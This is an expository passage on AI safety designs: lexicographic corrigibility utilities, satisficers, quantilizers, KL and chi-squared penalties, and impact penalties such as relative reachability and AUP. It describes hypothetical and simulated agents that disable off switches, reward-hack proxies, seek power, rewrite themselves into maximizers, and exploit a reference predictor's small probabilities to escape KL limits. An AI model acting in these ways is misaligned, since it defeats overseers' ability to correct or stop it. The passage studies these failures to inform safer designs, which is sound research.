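$$U = \alpha_1U_1 + \alpha_2U_2 + \alpha_3U_3 + \alpha_4U_4 + \alpha_5U_5, \qquad \alpha_1 > \alpha_2 > \alpha_3 > \alpha_4 > \alpha_5 > 0$$

| Score | What it measures |
|---|---|
| $U_1$, deference | +1 for waiting for the human's approval, −1 for acting without it or switching itself off |
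| $U_2$, access to the switch | A penalty for changing the probability that the off switch works |
| $U_3$, truthfulness | +1 if everything the agent tells the human is true, −1 otherwise |
| $U_4$, caution | A penalty of up to 1 for changing how well other goals could be achieved |
| $U_5$, the task | Ordinary usefulness, between −$B$ and $B$ |

Nayebi calls the design *lexicographic* because it works like alphabetical order, where the second letter matters only if the first letters are the same. The gaps between the weights have to be large enough to produce this effect. One of the three conditions is

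$$\alpha_1 > \alpha_3 + \tfrac{1}{2}\alpha_4 + B\alpha_5$$

An agent that acts without approval loses $2\alpha_1$ on deference. The most it could gain on truthfulness, caution and the task together is $2\alpha_3 + \alpha_4 + 2B\alpha_5$, which is less than $2\alpha_1$ under the condition.

For the hotel robot, $B$ is 60. Weights of 243, 123, 122, 121 and 1 satisfy the conditions if every irreversible action gets the full caution penalty. When the robot's estimate has narrowed to between 5 and 15, it still loses 0.5 on the task by asking an owner who is wrong 5% of the time, but it gains 486 on deference, so it asks. Like Russell's robot, it maximizes expected utility, but its reason for deferring doesn't depend on having anything left to learn.

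Nayebi proves that in a one-round off-switch game, an agent that maximizes this sum always waits for approval when it can, leaves the switch working and tells the truth. It pursues the task only within those limits. The result holds no matter what each player can see or how poor the human's decisions are.

An agent that always waits can miss higher payoffs. In the file-deletion example, an assistant with no way to describe its code would have to ask about legacy code too, even though running it without asking has a higher payoff. Carey had considered an agent that defers whenever shutdown is possible and objected that this defeats the purpose of giving an AI any autonomy.

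The theorem also doesn't guarantee that deferring will turn out well. Nayebi proves that an agent can be corrigible and harmful, or beneficial and not corrigible. A self-driving car that perfectly obeys a toddler, for example, may not be safe. To show that people benefit on average, he adds two assumptions: the human always stops an action that, given what they know, looks worse than shutting down, and immediate shutdown isn't harmful on average. He takes this part of the argument from Carey and Everitt's *Human Control* (2023).

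Designers would probably have to train a system to estimate the five scores, and its estimates would contain errors. Nayebi's abstract refers to a small mean-squared error, but his one-round theorem requires a limit on the *largest* error in any situation, which is much harder to establish. With the weights above, an error of 0.01 in the deference score could change the total by 2.43, and the theorem's limit on the probability of failure would then be above 100%. Weights of 5,000, 3,000, 2,000, 1,000 and 1 would reduce that limit to about 34%.

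His theorem for agents that act over many rounds covers only agents that heavily discount the future. It requires each safety margin to exceed $2\gamma/(1-\gamma)$ times a sum that includes all four safety weights, where $\gamma$ is the discount factor. The smallest margin is at most $\alpha_4$, and the four weights add up to more than $4\alpha_4$, so the condition can hold only if $\gamma$ is below 1/9. Such an agent values a payoff in the next round at less than a ninth of the same payoff now. Yudkowsky's objection is about agents that plan far ahead, which the theorem doesn't cover.

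The guarantee that people benefit over many rounds is even narrower. It requires the agent's expected task score to be at least $B$ even in the worst safe situation. Since $B$ is also the highest possible score, the agent would have to perform perfectly every time, and the formula then allows no error.

Nayebi also considers an attacker who overwrites the agent's values. He proves that no general procedure can determine whether an arbitrary agent will ever misbehave, because such a procedure would also solve the halting problem, which asks whether a given computer program will ever stop. But an efficient randomized check is possible over a limited number of steps.

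## Is an agent safer if it does not choose the best option?

Nayebi's agent and Russell's machine maximize different things, but both pick the option with the highest score. An older idea is that an agent should stop looking once it finds something good enough. Herbert Simon, an economist who also helped to found AI, developed this idea in papers of 1955 and 1956 and called it *satisficing*. He was concerned with limited information and computing power, not safety. People and animals rarely have enough of either to find the best option, so he suggested that they set an aspiration level and accept the first option that reaches it. Someone selling a house might decide on a price and take the first offer that matches it, without calculating the chance of a better one.

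Safety researchers are interested in satisficing for a different reason. The planner that neglected clean air did the most damage when it spent its whole budget on roads, so a planner that stopped at an adequate road network might leave some money for clean air. On this view, an agent should satisfice even if it could easily find the best plan.

### Why a threshold is not enough

A threshold separates acceptable plans from unacceptable ones, but it doesn't determine which acceptable plan the agent will choose. If an agent needs ten paperclips, buying a box meets the threshold, and so does taking over a steelworks. Simon's house seller can ignore this problem because other people make the offers and none is dangerous. A machine that generates its own plans may find a dangerous one first.

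A designer could tell the agent to choose the plan most likely to reach the threshold, but this turns it back into a maximizer. Let $V$ be a utility function that is 1 if $U$ is at least the threshold $t$ and 0 otherwise. The expected value of $V$ is the probability of reaching the threshold, so the agent is maximizing expected utility with $V$ in place of $U$. After making its ten paperclips, it could always raise that probability a little by counting them again, building better counting instruments, or stopping anyone who might take the paperclips away.

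Applying the threshold to *expected* utility removes this incentive. Armstrong uses this version in *Satisficers want to become maximisers* (2011), where an agent with a target of nine paperclips meets its target once it is 90% sure of having made ten. But a reader pointed out that the same agent would accept a one in $10^{100}$ chance of making $10^{101}$ paperclips, because the expected number is ten, above its target.

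Armstrong's main argument is that a satisficer can reach its target by turning itself into a maximizer. A maximizer of $U$ achieves at least as much expected utility as a satisficer would in the same position, so this succeeds whenever the satisficer has a strategy that works. For a machine that can rewrite its own code, it may also be simpler than carrying out that strategy. He concludes that we should assume satisficers are as likely to be dangerous as maximizers unless their designers have found a very reliable way to prevent this change.

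The title overstates what the argument proves. A satisficer would accept becoming a maximizer, but it would also accept any other plan that reaches its threshold, and once it has found one, it has no reason to change itself. A reader supplied a case where it does have a reason. Sally needs an expected nine paperclips and is about to appear on a game show. If she loses a coin toss, she gets eight. If she wins, the host offers her nine, and she gets ten if she refuses. As a satisficer she would accept the nine, so her expected total before the toss is 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 9 = 8.5, which is too low. As a maximizer she would hold out for ten and expect 0.5 × 8 + 0.5 × 10 = 9, which reaches her target, so she rewrites herself as a maximizer. She could avoid rewriting herself by choosing a whole strategy before the show, but the only strategy that reaches her target is the one a maximizer would follow.

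Satisficing doesn't clearly remove *instrumental incentives* either. Alex Turner argued in a 2021 post that satisficers also tend to seek power, and Turner and Tadepalli (2022) proved a general result of this kind in *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power*. In their Pac-Man example, the game can end in three ways: a ghost kills Pac-Man, he eats a cherry, or he eats an apple. There are six ways to assign utilities of 10, 5 and 0 to these endings. A maximizer lets the ghost kill Pac-Man under two of them and keeps him alive under four, because staying alive leads to more of the endings.

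The theorem applies to any *retargetable* decision procedure. Roughly, a procedure is retargetable if, whenever an assignment of utilities leads the agent to die, rearranging those utilities can lead it to live. An agent using such a procedure lives under at least as many assignments as it dies under. A satisficer that accepts anything worth 5 or more, and picks at random if two endings qualify, meets this condition. Averaged over the six assignments, it survives two thirds of the time, the same rate as the maximizer.

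An agent that ignores its goal and picks an ending at random also survives two thirds of the time, and Turner and Tadepalli count it as retargetable too. So their theorem is good evidence that a threshold doesn't remove the tendency to stay alive, but it doesn't show that satisficers would pursue power as effectively as maximizers. The rule for choosing among acceptable endings can matter more than the threshold. For example, a satisficer that let the ghost kill it whenever that was acceptable would die under four of the six assignments.

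Jobst Heitzig and colleagues use this freedom in their *aspiration-based designs*. The agent receives a target, such as a range for the expected result, and uses explicit safety criteria to choose among the ways of meeting it. For example, it might prefer plans that give it little control over its surroundings. Armstrong's argument is weaker against an agent whose target has an upper limit, since a maximizer would exceed that limit. Heitzig doubts that choosing at random among acceptable plans would be safe enough, because dangerous ways of reaching a goal may not be rare.

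A limited target can still be a bad one. One critic of these designs argued that an agent that wants only a few trillion paperclips might still find that the surest way to get them is to prevent people from interfering. Heitzig replied that the system should refuse tasks that conflict with other people's goals, and that a human jury might have to approve the plans of the most powerful systems. But recognizing such tasks requires some knowledge of what people want, so the designer still faces part of the problem that Russell's approach addresses. Heitzig and colleagues present their designs as one potentially necessary ingredient of a safe system.

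### Quantilizers

Jessica Taylor's *quantilizer*, published in 2016, chooses at random, but from a distribution that people have reason to trust. It works as follows:

1. The designer supplies a base distribution $\gamma$ over actions, such as the actions a human would be likely to take, and a fraction $q$.
2. The agent ranks the actions by expected utility.
3. It keeps the best actions until their combined probability under $\gamma$ is $q$. If the last action would take the total over $q$, it keeps only part of that action's probability.
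4. It picks one of the remaining actions at random, in proportion to the probability it kept for each.

With $q = 1$, the agent imitates the base distribution $\gamma$. As $q$ approaches zero, it becomes a maximizer restricted to actions that have nonzero probability under $\gamma$.

The safety guarantee follows from step 4. The agent divides the probabilities it kept by $q$ so that they add up to 1. If $Q(a)$ is the probability that the quantilizer takes action $a$, then for every action

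$$Q(a) \leq \frac{\gamma(a)}{q}$$

Now let $c(a)$ be any cost that is never negative, including one that nobody has thought of. Multiplying both sides by $c(a)$ and adding up over the actions gives

$$\sum_a Q(a)\,c(a) \;\leq\; \frac{1}{q}\sum_a \gamma(a)\,c(a)$$

The expected harm from using the quantilizer is therefore at most $1/q$ times the expected harm from acting on the base distribution. If harmful plans have a combined probability of 1 in 100,000 under $\gamma$ and $q$ is 0.01, the quantilizer chooses a harmful plan with a probability of at most 1 in 1,000, even if they are all in the top 1%. A maximizer that ranked a harmful plan first would choose it with certainty.

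The same reasoning limits Armstrong's problem. MIRI explains that building a maximizer may be a good way to satisfice but isn't necessarily a good way to quantilize. If people almost never respond to a task by building a maximizer, a quantilizer based on their behaviour will rarely do so either, even if it rates that option highly.

Quantilizing is also the best rule for a designer who knows only that the cost is never negative. Suppose the designer requires the expected cost to be at most $1/q$ times its value under $\gamma$, whatever the cost function is. Then the agent can give each action $a$ a probability of at most $\gamma(a)/q$, because if it gave some action more, a cost function that was zero everywhere else would break the requirement. A quantilizer gets the most expected utility within these limits by giving the best action its maximum probability, then the next best, and so on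 until the probabilities add up to 1.

A quantilizer is very cautious about unknown costs because it prepares for the worst cost function that the constraint allows. Russell's machine would instead average over possible costs, weighted by a prior. The quantilizer needs no such prior, but it needs a trustworthy base distribution.

The three answers from the first section show why the choice of $q$ matters. Answer C, the worst, is rare in ordinary output but has the highest proxy reward.

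| $q$ | Chance of C | Average true acceptability |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (imitation) | 2% | 0.74 |
| 0.5 | 4% | 0.88 |
| 0.1 | 20% | 0.80 |
| 0.02 or less | 100% | 0.40 |

A quantilizer with $q = 0.5$ does better than either imitation or maximizing, because it excludes B and rarely chooses C. But the designer has to choose $q$ without seeing the last column. Even the best $q$ wouldn't help if every action with a high proxy reward were harmful, because then the problem would be the proxy itself rather than how hard the agent optimizes it.

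### Where the guarantee runs out

The bound only limits the quantilizer's risk relative to its base distribution, so it gives little protection if that distribution is dangerous. A 1 in 1,000 chance of failure is acceptable if failure means a ruined batch of paperclips, but not if it means human extinction. A designer could reduce that chance by raising $q$, but the agent would then be little better than the humans it imitates.

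It is also unclear where the distribution should come from. If a machine learning system predicted human behaviour very accurately, it might assign almost all the probability to one action in each situation, leaving the quantilizer almost nothing to choose from. A less accurate system would give a distribution with more options, but many would be included because the system lacked the information to rule them out, rather than because people might sensibly have chosen them.

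Quantilizing also gives weaker protection when an agent makes repeated choices. If an agent makes six decisions in a row and quantilizes each one separately with $q = 0.1$, it could make a particular combination of six actions up to a million times more likely than the base distribution would. Taylor gives the example of a trading program that buys or sells one share every minute, where the base distribution is a coin toss. With $q = 0.5$, the program can choose whether to buy or sell each minute. Suppose another computer records every sale as a 1 and every purchase as a 0, and after a million minutes runs the record as a program. The trading agent can then write any program it chooses, even though none of its trades is more than twice as likely as under the base distribution.

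The agent could quantilize over whole plans instead, but it would gain less. For example, it might face two decisions, each worth between 0 and 1, with all values equally likely under the base distribution. Taking the top eighth in each decision separately gives an average total of 1.875 and could multiply the expected harm by 64. Taking the top eighth of all *pairs* gives an average total of about 1.67 and could multiply the expected harm by only eight. Choosing separately also raises the expected harm at most eightfold if the harms from different decisions add up, but in the trading example the harm comes entirely from the combination of decisions.

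The assumption that costs are never negative rules out a less obvious problem. Suppose ordinary human actions have a 1 in 1,000 chance of causing an unforeseen disaster and the same chance of an equally large unforeseen benefit, so the two cancel out on average. A quantilizer with $q = 0.01$ could have up to a 10% chance of causing the disaster and no chance of the benefit, because nothing in its utility function favours the actions that lead to the benefit. Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, works out which strategy has the best guaranteed performance under different assumptions about the *hidden reward*, the part of what people want that the proxy leaves out. In each case, Carey assumes the hidden reward isn't too bad on average when humans demonstrate the task.

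| What the designer knows about the hidden reward | Strategy with the best guarantee |
|---|---|
| It can be arbitrarily bad but has an upper limit | Quantilizing |
| It can be arbitrarily good but has a lower limit | Imitating people or maximizing the proxy, depending on the numbers |
| It has no limit in either direction | Imitating people |

Quantilizing is therefore best where there are many ways to do unexpected harm and few ways to do unexpected good. This may be true of many narrow tasks, but it seems less likely to be true of actions with large and lasting effects.

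A more radical criticism is that a quantilizer is just a maximizer with a few bits of choice. Suppose an agent uses a random number generator to list plans from the base distribution. About one in a hundred will be in the top 1%, so the agent can expect to find one within the first few hundred. Writing down that plan's position in the list takes only about eight bits, so a maximizer that could send only eight bits to the outside world would do about as well as a 0.01-quantilizer. The critic added that the reverse is also roughly true, and that researchers had already considered restricting an AI's output and weren't satisfied with it.

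The reverse claim holds only if the base distribution makes plans with short descriptions fairly probable, so that the best short plan makes up a noticeable share of the distribution. "Build a powerful maximizer" is a short description, and under such a distribution a quantilizer might well choose that plan. People seldom build one, so a distribution of human actions would give the plan very little probability. The argument is a good reason to avoid base distributions that favour simple plans, but it doesn't refute quantilizing in general.

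### A test with human demonstrations

Carey also tested quantilizers in three simulated games, using recordings of people playing them. The quantilizers learned to imitate only the recordings with the highest proxy reward, with cutoffs ranging from the top half to the top 1%. Carey compared them with an agent that imitated all the recordings and one that used reinforcement learning to maximize the proxy reward.

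| Game | Recordings | Proxy reward | What the designer really wanted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mountain Car | 901 | How far right the car is | To reach the finish quickly |
| Hopper | 3,835 | How far the robot leans forward | To stay up and move forward |
| Video Pinball | 380 | The game's score | A high score without trapping the ball between two bumpers |

The maximizers got high proxy rewards but poor true scores in all three games. One parked its car on the right-hand hill and never went to the finish, and another made the hopping robot lean forward and fall over. The quantilizers did better than the maximizers in every game.

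Quantilizers compared less favourably with imitation. The quantilizer that used the top 1% of recordings clearly beat the imitator in Hopper, but quantilizers did somewhat worse than the imitator in the other two games, including pinball. The theory suggests the opposite, since pinball is the only one of the three games where the guarantee applies. A shortage of data may partly explain this, because the top 1% of recordings is about 38 in Hopper but only four in pinball. The experiment supports the claim that quantilizing protects against a bad proxy, but it gives much weaker support to the claim that a quantilizer is more useful than an agent that simply copies people.

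*Quantilization*, an overview page on the forum LessWrong, describes the quantilizer as more of a theoretical tool than a design anyone could build. But language model developers routinely use a related method.

### Staying close to a reference policy

When developers train a language model with RLHF, they usually subtract a penalty from the reward if the model's behaviour moves away from that of an earlier version, which serves as the reference. The penalty is based on the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. For a new policy $\pi$ and a reference policy $\pi_0$, this is

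$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\,\log\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)}$$

where $y$ is a possible output. The divergence is zero if the two policies are the same, and it grows as the new policy favours outputs that are rare under the reference. The training objective is the expected reward minus $\beta$ times the divergence, so a larger $\beta$ keeps the policy closer to the reference. If we set the derivative of this objective to zero, while requiring the probabilities to add up to 1, we get the best policy:

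$$\pi^*(y) \;\propto\; \pi_0(y)\,e^{R(y)/\beta}$$

*RL with KL penalties is better viewed as Bayesian inference* (2022) interprets this formula as updating a prior, with $\pi_0$ as the prior and the reward as the evidence. *On-Policy Self-Distillation with Sampled Demonstrations Reduces Output Diversity* (2026) also derives the formula and calls the result an exponential tilt of the reference policy. An output that the reference policy never produces keeps a probability of zero, as with a quantilizer.

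With a penalty of $\beta = 0.03$, the policy chooses A of the three answers about 92% of the time and C about 7%, for an average acceptability of 0.86. With $\beta = 0.001$, it almost always chooses C.

The penalty doesn't put a fixed cap on how much more likely any one output can become, as a quantilizer does. It uses the logarithm of the ratio between the two probabilities, which grows slowly, so a policy can make a very rare output common at a moderate cost. Laidlaw, Singhal and Dragan (2024), in *Correlated Proxies*, recommend replacing it with the *chi-squared divergence* ($\chi^2$), which penalizes rare outputs much more heavily:

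$$\chi^2(\pi\,\|\,\pi_0) = \sum_y \pi(y)\left(\frac{\pi(y)}{\pi_0(y)} - 1\right)$$

We can compare the three measures on the earlier example, where harmful plans have a probability of 1 in 100,000 under the reference. A 0.01-quantilizer can have a KL divergence of at most 4.6 and a $\chi^2$ divergence of at most 99. If a designer used these numbers as limits for other agents, the highest probabilities they could give to the harmful plans would be:

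| Limit on the agent | Highest probability of a harmful plan |
|---|---|
| No action more than 100 times as likely as under the reference (a 0.01-quantilizer) | 0.1% |
| $\chi^2$ divergence of at most 99 | 3.1% |
| KL divergence of at most 4.6 | 46% |

To reach their recommendation, Laidlaw and colleagues first define a proxy reward as one that has some positive correlation $r$ with the true reward when the reference policy is acting. *Reward hacking* occurs if optimizing the proxy produces a policy with a lower true reward than the reference policy. The three answers fit this definition. On ordinary output the proxy's correlation with true acceptability is 0.88, because C is too rare to affect it much, yet a maximizer's acceptability is only 0.40, compared with 0.74 for the untuned model.

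Their main theorem gives a lower limit on the improvement in true reward. If we measure each reward in standard deviations under the reference policy,

$$\text{true gain} \;\geq\; \frac{1}{r}\left(\text{proxy gain} - \sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

For the quantilizer with $q = 0.5$, this formula guarantees an average acceptability of at least 0.83, and the actual average is 0.88. For the maximizer, it guarantees only 0.37, because the divergence is so large that a high correlation on ordinary output provides almost no assurance. A designer would have to estimate $r$ to use the formula, but wouldn't need to know in advance what C looks like or why it is bad.

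The divergence in the theorem covers the situations an agent gets into as well as its actions. Laidlaw and colleagues illustrate the difference with a simulated program that gives insulin to patients with diabetes. Its proxy reward puts too much weight on the cost of insulin. A policy that gives slightly less insulin each time looks very similar to the reference policy when we compare single actions, but over many steps the patient's blood glucose ends up far outside the healthy range. So they penalize differences from the reference policy's *occupancy measure*, which is how often the agent visits each situation and takes each action there. They can't calculate this divergence directly, so they estimate it using a second network trained to distinguish the new policy's behaviour from the reference policy's.

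They tested this in five settings. In a traffic simulator, for instance, the proxy was average speed, and a maximizer learned to block the on-ramps so that cars already on the highway could go faster. For the chatbot, a larger reward model played the part of the true reward and a smaller one was the proxy. The chatbot answers only once, so penalizing actions and penalizing situations amount to the same thing. Higher numbers are better in every column:

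| Training method | Traffic (thousands) | Pandemic policy | Blood glucose (thousands) | Chatbot | Watering tomatoes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference policy | −2.28 | −12.26 | −72.6 | 16.37 | 5.86 |
| Proxy with no penalty | −57.38 | −29.57 | −599.0 | 9.16 | 2.35 |
| KL penalty on actions | −1.33 | −12.20 | −73.4 | 16.81 | 6.33 |
| $\chi^2$ penalty on situations and actions | −1.15 | −11.17 | −47.6 | 16.94 | 9.17 |
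| Training on the true reward | −0.93 | −2.65 | −43.4 | not tested | 8.54 |

Without a penalty, every agent did much worse than the reference. The usual KL penalty prevented most of the damage, but it left the glucose and pandemic agents no better than when they started. With the new penalty, the glucose agent gained most of the improvement it could have achieved with the true reward. The new penalty helped much less in the pandemic simulator, and its advantage over the KL penalty for the chatbot was small compared with the variation between training runs.

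Laidlaw and colleagues chose the strength of each penalty by checking which gave the best true reward. Designers can't do this in practice because they don't have the true reward, which is why they use a proxy. However, the new penalty performed well over a wider range of strengths, which makes it easier to set without knowing the true reward.

### When the reference is only a prediction

All of these guarantees assume that the reference policy is safe. For language models, the reference is usually a network that has learned to predict what people write. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but don't do anything I wouldn't do* that staying close to a prediction of what trustworthy people would do is quite different from staying close to what they would actually do. The paper's co-authors include Russell, who favours objective uncertainty over a fixed reward.

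Suppose trustworthy people would never take a certain action, and a good predictor of their behavior gives it a very small probability. The predictor is close to the people, and an agent that copies the predictor is close to the predictor. But the agent's KL divergence from the people is infinite, because it sometimes takes the action they would never take.

Cohen and colleagues show that an agent can exploit this on purpose. They consider an ideal Bayesian predictor that gives some probability to every computable pattern of behaviour, and more to patterns that a shorter program can produce. For any hypothesis about how people behave, there is a second that makes the same predictions until some event that has never happened before, after which people start to maximize the agent's reward. The evidence so far fits both equally well, so the predictor can't rule out the second and can only consider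 it less likely because it is more complicated. If the second hypothesis needs $\Delta$ more bits of program, it keeps at least $2^{-\Delta}$ times the probability of the first.

The predictor therefore assigns some probability to an agent waiting for the event and then maximizing its reward. $\Delta$ limits the agent's total KL divergence from that point on, and $\Delta$ can be small because the agent's utility function may just add up its rewards, which takes very little code, and many events that have never happened before are easy to describe. The limit doesn't depend on how long the agent then acts, or on how safely people behaved in the training data.

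Suppose $\Delta$ is 100 bits, so that the predictor gives this behaviour a probability of about $2^{-100}$. By our calculation, an agent with a KL limit of 4.6 for its whole lifetime could still behave this way with a probability of about 7%. A 0.01-quantilizer that chose among whole lifetimes of behaviour could do so with a negligible probability of at most $100 \times 2^{-100}$. But the quantilizer could improve very little on the predictor, because it would have to spread that factor of 100 over every decision it ever makes.

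More training data helps little, because it makes the predictor more accurate about familiar situations and the argument concerns unfamiliar ones. Extra data helps only in that the simplest new events stop being new once the data includes them. Cohen and colleagues prove that the complexity of the simplest event still missing from the data grows more slowly than any computable function that goes to infinity. They compare this with self-driving cars, whose developers keep encountering new road conditions despite enormous datasets.

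Real language models aren't ideal Bayesian predictors, so Cohen and colleagues also ran an experiment. They used reinforcement learning to train Mixtral-8x7B, an openly available language model, with a penalty for moving away from its original predictions. The original model tended not to rule out simple behaviours, and the trained agent exploited this. Cohen and colleagues call the results bad but not catastrophic. They acknowledge that the experiment doesn't test one step of the argument, the claim that policies with nearly maximal reward are simple.

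Replacing the KL divergence isn't always an improvement. Cohen and colleagues warn that a limit on *total variation distance*, the largest difference between the probabilities that two policies assign to any event, would be much worse even if the predictor were perfect. A limit of 0.01 on this distance would allow a 1% chance of a disaster that people would never cause. The $\chi^2$ divergence is much stricter than KL about behaviour with a probability of $2^{-100}$, but it doesn't protect against harmful behaviour to which a poor predictor assigns a fairly high probability.

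Cohen and colleagues therefore propose replacing the reference policy with an imitator that asks a person for help when it is uncertain what that person would do, instead of dividing its probability among every action it can't rule out. They summarize the new rule as "Don't do anything I mightn't do". In theory this avoids the problem, because the agent no longer has small probabilities to amplify in new situations. But the exact imitator would take far too much computation to run, and they had no way to test an approximation.

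## Can a penalty on side effects replace knowledge of human preferences?

An *impact penalty* keeps the world close to how it would have been without the agent, whereas quantilizers and KL penalties keep the agent's behaviour close to behaviour that people trust. If a designer wants a robot to carry a box across a room, a complete reward function would have to mention the vases, the furniture, the cat and much else. With an impact penalty, the designer describes only the task, and the robot is discouraged from changing anything else. *Low Impact Artificial Intelligences* (Armstrong and Levinstein, 2017) proposes that a good definition of low impact could stop even a powerful AI with a dangerous goal from changing the world very much.

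An agent with an impact penalty is still a maximizer. At time $t$, when the world is in state $s_t$, it receives

$$R(s_t) - \lambda\,d(s_t, b_t)$$

and it looks for the policy with the highest expected total. $R$ is the reward for the task. The designer also has to choose three other things:

- The *baseline* $b_t$ is a state to compare the world with, such as the state it would be in if the agent had done nothing.
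- The *deviation measure* $d$ gives a number for how far the actual state is from the baseline.
- The *weight* $\lambda$ determines how much deviation counts against the task reward.

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, prefer a penalty on side effects to a ban on irreversible actions. A robot saves only a little time by breaking a vase in its path, so a moderate penalty is enough to make it go around. A robot making an omelette has to break eggs, and it will do so if the reward is larger than the penalty. A ban would forbid breaking the eggs as well as the vase.

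### Two ways to measure impact

Krakovna and colleagues measure impact by how much of the world's range of possible states the agent puts out of reach. Their *relative reachability* measure is

$$d_{RR}(s_t, b_t) = \frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s \in S} \max\big(\mathrm{Reach}(b_t, s) - \mathrm{Reach}(s_t, s),\; 0\big)$$

In the simplest version, $\mathrm{Reach}(x, s)$ is 1 if the agent can get from state $x$ to state $s$, and 0 if it can't. In another version, the value gets smaller as the number of steps the agent needs to get from $x$ to $s$ increases.

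Suppose a room is a three-by-three grid with a vase on the middle square. A robot starts at the middle of the left side and gets 50 points for reaching the middle of the right side, and the game continues after that. It loses a point for each move. The straight route takes two moves and breaks the vase, while going around the vase takes four.

The room has 17 possible states. The robot can be on any of eight squares with the vase intact, or on any of nine with it broken. All 17 states are reachable at the start, but breaking the vase makes the eight with the vase intact permanently unreachable, so the deviation is 8/17, or about 0.47. If the robot incurs the penalty once, the straight route scores $48 - 0.47\lambda$ and the way round scores 46, so the robot goes round if $\lambda$ is above 4.25. If the robot got its 50 points for breaking the object, as with an egg for an omelette, it would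 still break the object with any $\lambda$ up to about 104.

Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019), in *Conservative Agency*, replace states with goals. Their method, *attainable utility preservation* (AUP), uses a set of auxiliary reward functions and penalizes the agent for changing how well it could do on them:

$$R_{AUP}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\,\frac{\sum_i \left|Q_i(s,a) - Q_i(s,\varnothing)\right|}{\sum_i Q_i(s,\varnothing)}$$

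$Q_i(s,a)$ is the total reward, with later rewards discounted, that the agent would expect from auxiliary function $i$ if it took action $a$ in state $s$ and then acted optimally for that function. The symbol $\varnothing$ stands for doing nothing.

The auxiliary functions can be random. Turner and colleagues reason that wrecking a machine or spilling paint makes many different goals harder to achieve, and that people's actual goal is likely to be one of them.

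We can test this in the room with the vase. Suppose one auxiliary function gives a point for every step in which the vase is intact, and another gives a point for every step in which it is broken. Together they don't encode a preference about the vase. With a discount factor of 0.9, the first has a value of 10 if the robot waits and 0 if it breaks the vase now. The second has a value of 9 if the robot waits, because it can break the vase on the next step, and 10 if it breaks the vase now. Breaking the vase therefore has a penalty of $\lambda(10+1)/19$, or about $0.58\lambda$. The four moves of the longer route have a total penalty of $0.19\lambda$, because they slightly change how soon the robot could break the vase. The robot takes the longer route if $\lambda$ is above about 5.2.

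The penalty protects the vase without any information about whether people like vases, because breaking the vase is irreversible, whereas leaving it alone only delays the goal of breaking it by one step.

### What should the agent compare the world with?

Nothing in that room changes unless the robot acts. In a world where other things happen too, each of the usual baselines can cause trouble:

| Baseline | How the world would be | What can go wrong |
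|---|---|---|
| Starting state | As it was when the agent began | The agent takes sushi off a conveyor belt so that a customer can't eat it |
| Inaction | As if the agent had never acted | The agent gets its reward for saving a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, then puts it back on the belt to break |
| Stepwise inaction | As if the agent had done nothing on its last step | The agent opens the front door to go shopping and has no reason to close it, although the wind may knock over a vase |

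Researchers call the second failure *offsetting*. The vase would have broken without the agent, so an intact vase counts as a deviation for as long as it lasts. The stepwise baseline prevents offsetting by penalizing each action only once. But *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) points out that some offsetting is desirable. Suppose a robot opens a door, and the wind will break a vase unless the robot closes it again. The stepwise baseline penalizes the robot for the broken vase as soon as it opens the door, and closing the door doesn't remove that penalty. If the measure penalizes changes in both directions, the robot gets a second penalty for saving the vase.

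Krakovna and colleagues tested the sushi and vase cases in small gridworlds, along with a third where a box blocks the agent's way and the shortest route pushes it permanently into a corner. On a scale where 1 is the best behaviour, an agent with no penalty scored 0.8 with the sushi, 0.98 with the vase and 0 with the box. With the stepwise baseline, relative reachability and attainable utility both did nearly as well as possible in all three worlds. With the starting-state baseline, both scored 0 with the sushi, and most versions that used the inaction baseline put the vase back on the belt. In the sushi and vase worlds, the main danger came from a badly chosen penalty.

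A simpler measure, based only on whether the agent could return to the baseline state, failed with the box no matter which baseline was used. Pushing the box in any direction made an exact return impossible, so the agent got the maximum penalty on either route and took the shorter one. The same measure would penalize breaking one vase as much as breaking a hundred.

Doing nothing may also be dangerous. If an agent driving along a winding road does nothing, the car crashes. Spilling coffee in the car then adds little to the penalty, because the baseline for comparison is a crashed car. Lindner and colleagues conclude that tasks that require continuous control need a safe default policy, and that nobody knows how to specify one in general.

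### Off switches

Turner and colleagues compared their method with relative reachability and an ordinary reinforcement learner in five gridworlds:

| What the agent should avoid | Ordinary learner | Relative reachability | AUP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pushing a crate into a corner | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Bumping into a person | Failed | Passed | Passed |
| Disabling its off switch | Failed | Failed | Passed |
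| Saving a vase, then putting it back | Passed | Failed | Passed |
| Stopping a pallet on its way to someone | Passed | Passed | Passed |

Relative reachability failed the off-switch test because it counts only the options an agent loses, and an agent that stays on loses none. AUP also counts gains, so it penalizes an agent for making itself harder to stop. Relative reachability failed the vase test because it used the inaction baseline. Turner and colleagues expect that it would pass all five tests if it used the stepwise baseline and counted gains. The comparison is therefore stronger evidence for those two choices than for measuring auxiliary goals instead of reachable states.

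The AUP agent in the table also had a perfect model of its world and could look nine steps ahead. A version without a model disabled the switch. It compared disabling the switch with waiting one step, and it could still disable the switch after waiting, so the penalty was at most 1. Comparing staying on with shutting down would have given a penalty of 250. This version left the switch alone only when $\lambda$ was above 1, but then it never reached the goal in the other worlds, because reaching the goal ended the game and every auxiliary opportunity with it, which reduced the reward from 1 to $1-\lambda$.

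### Larger tests

*Safety Aware Reinforcement Learning (SARL)* (2020) observes that most early research on side effects used grids small enough to store a value for every state. *SafeLife 1.0* (2019) introduced a harder test based on Conway's Game of Life, in which cells on a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbours they have. The agent gets points for building patterns of grey cells or removing red ones. Green cells don't affect its reward, and researchers measure side effects by how far the green patterns end up from where they would have been without the agent.

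Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020), in *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, used AUP with a single auxiliary reward. The agent first moved around at random, and a neural network learned to compress what it saw into one number, which became the auxiliary reward. The table compares the trained agent with one that used the same learning algorithm without a penalty:

| Task | Reward | Side effects |
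|---|---|---|
| Building patterns | Higher | 28% |
| Removing red cells | About the same | About 75% |
| Building among more green cells | Lower | 63% |
| Building while yellow cells appear at random | 111% | 39% |

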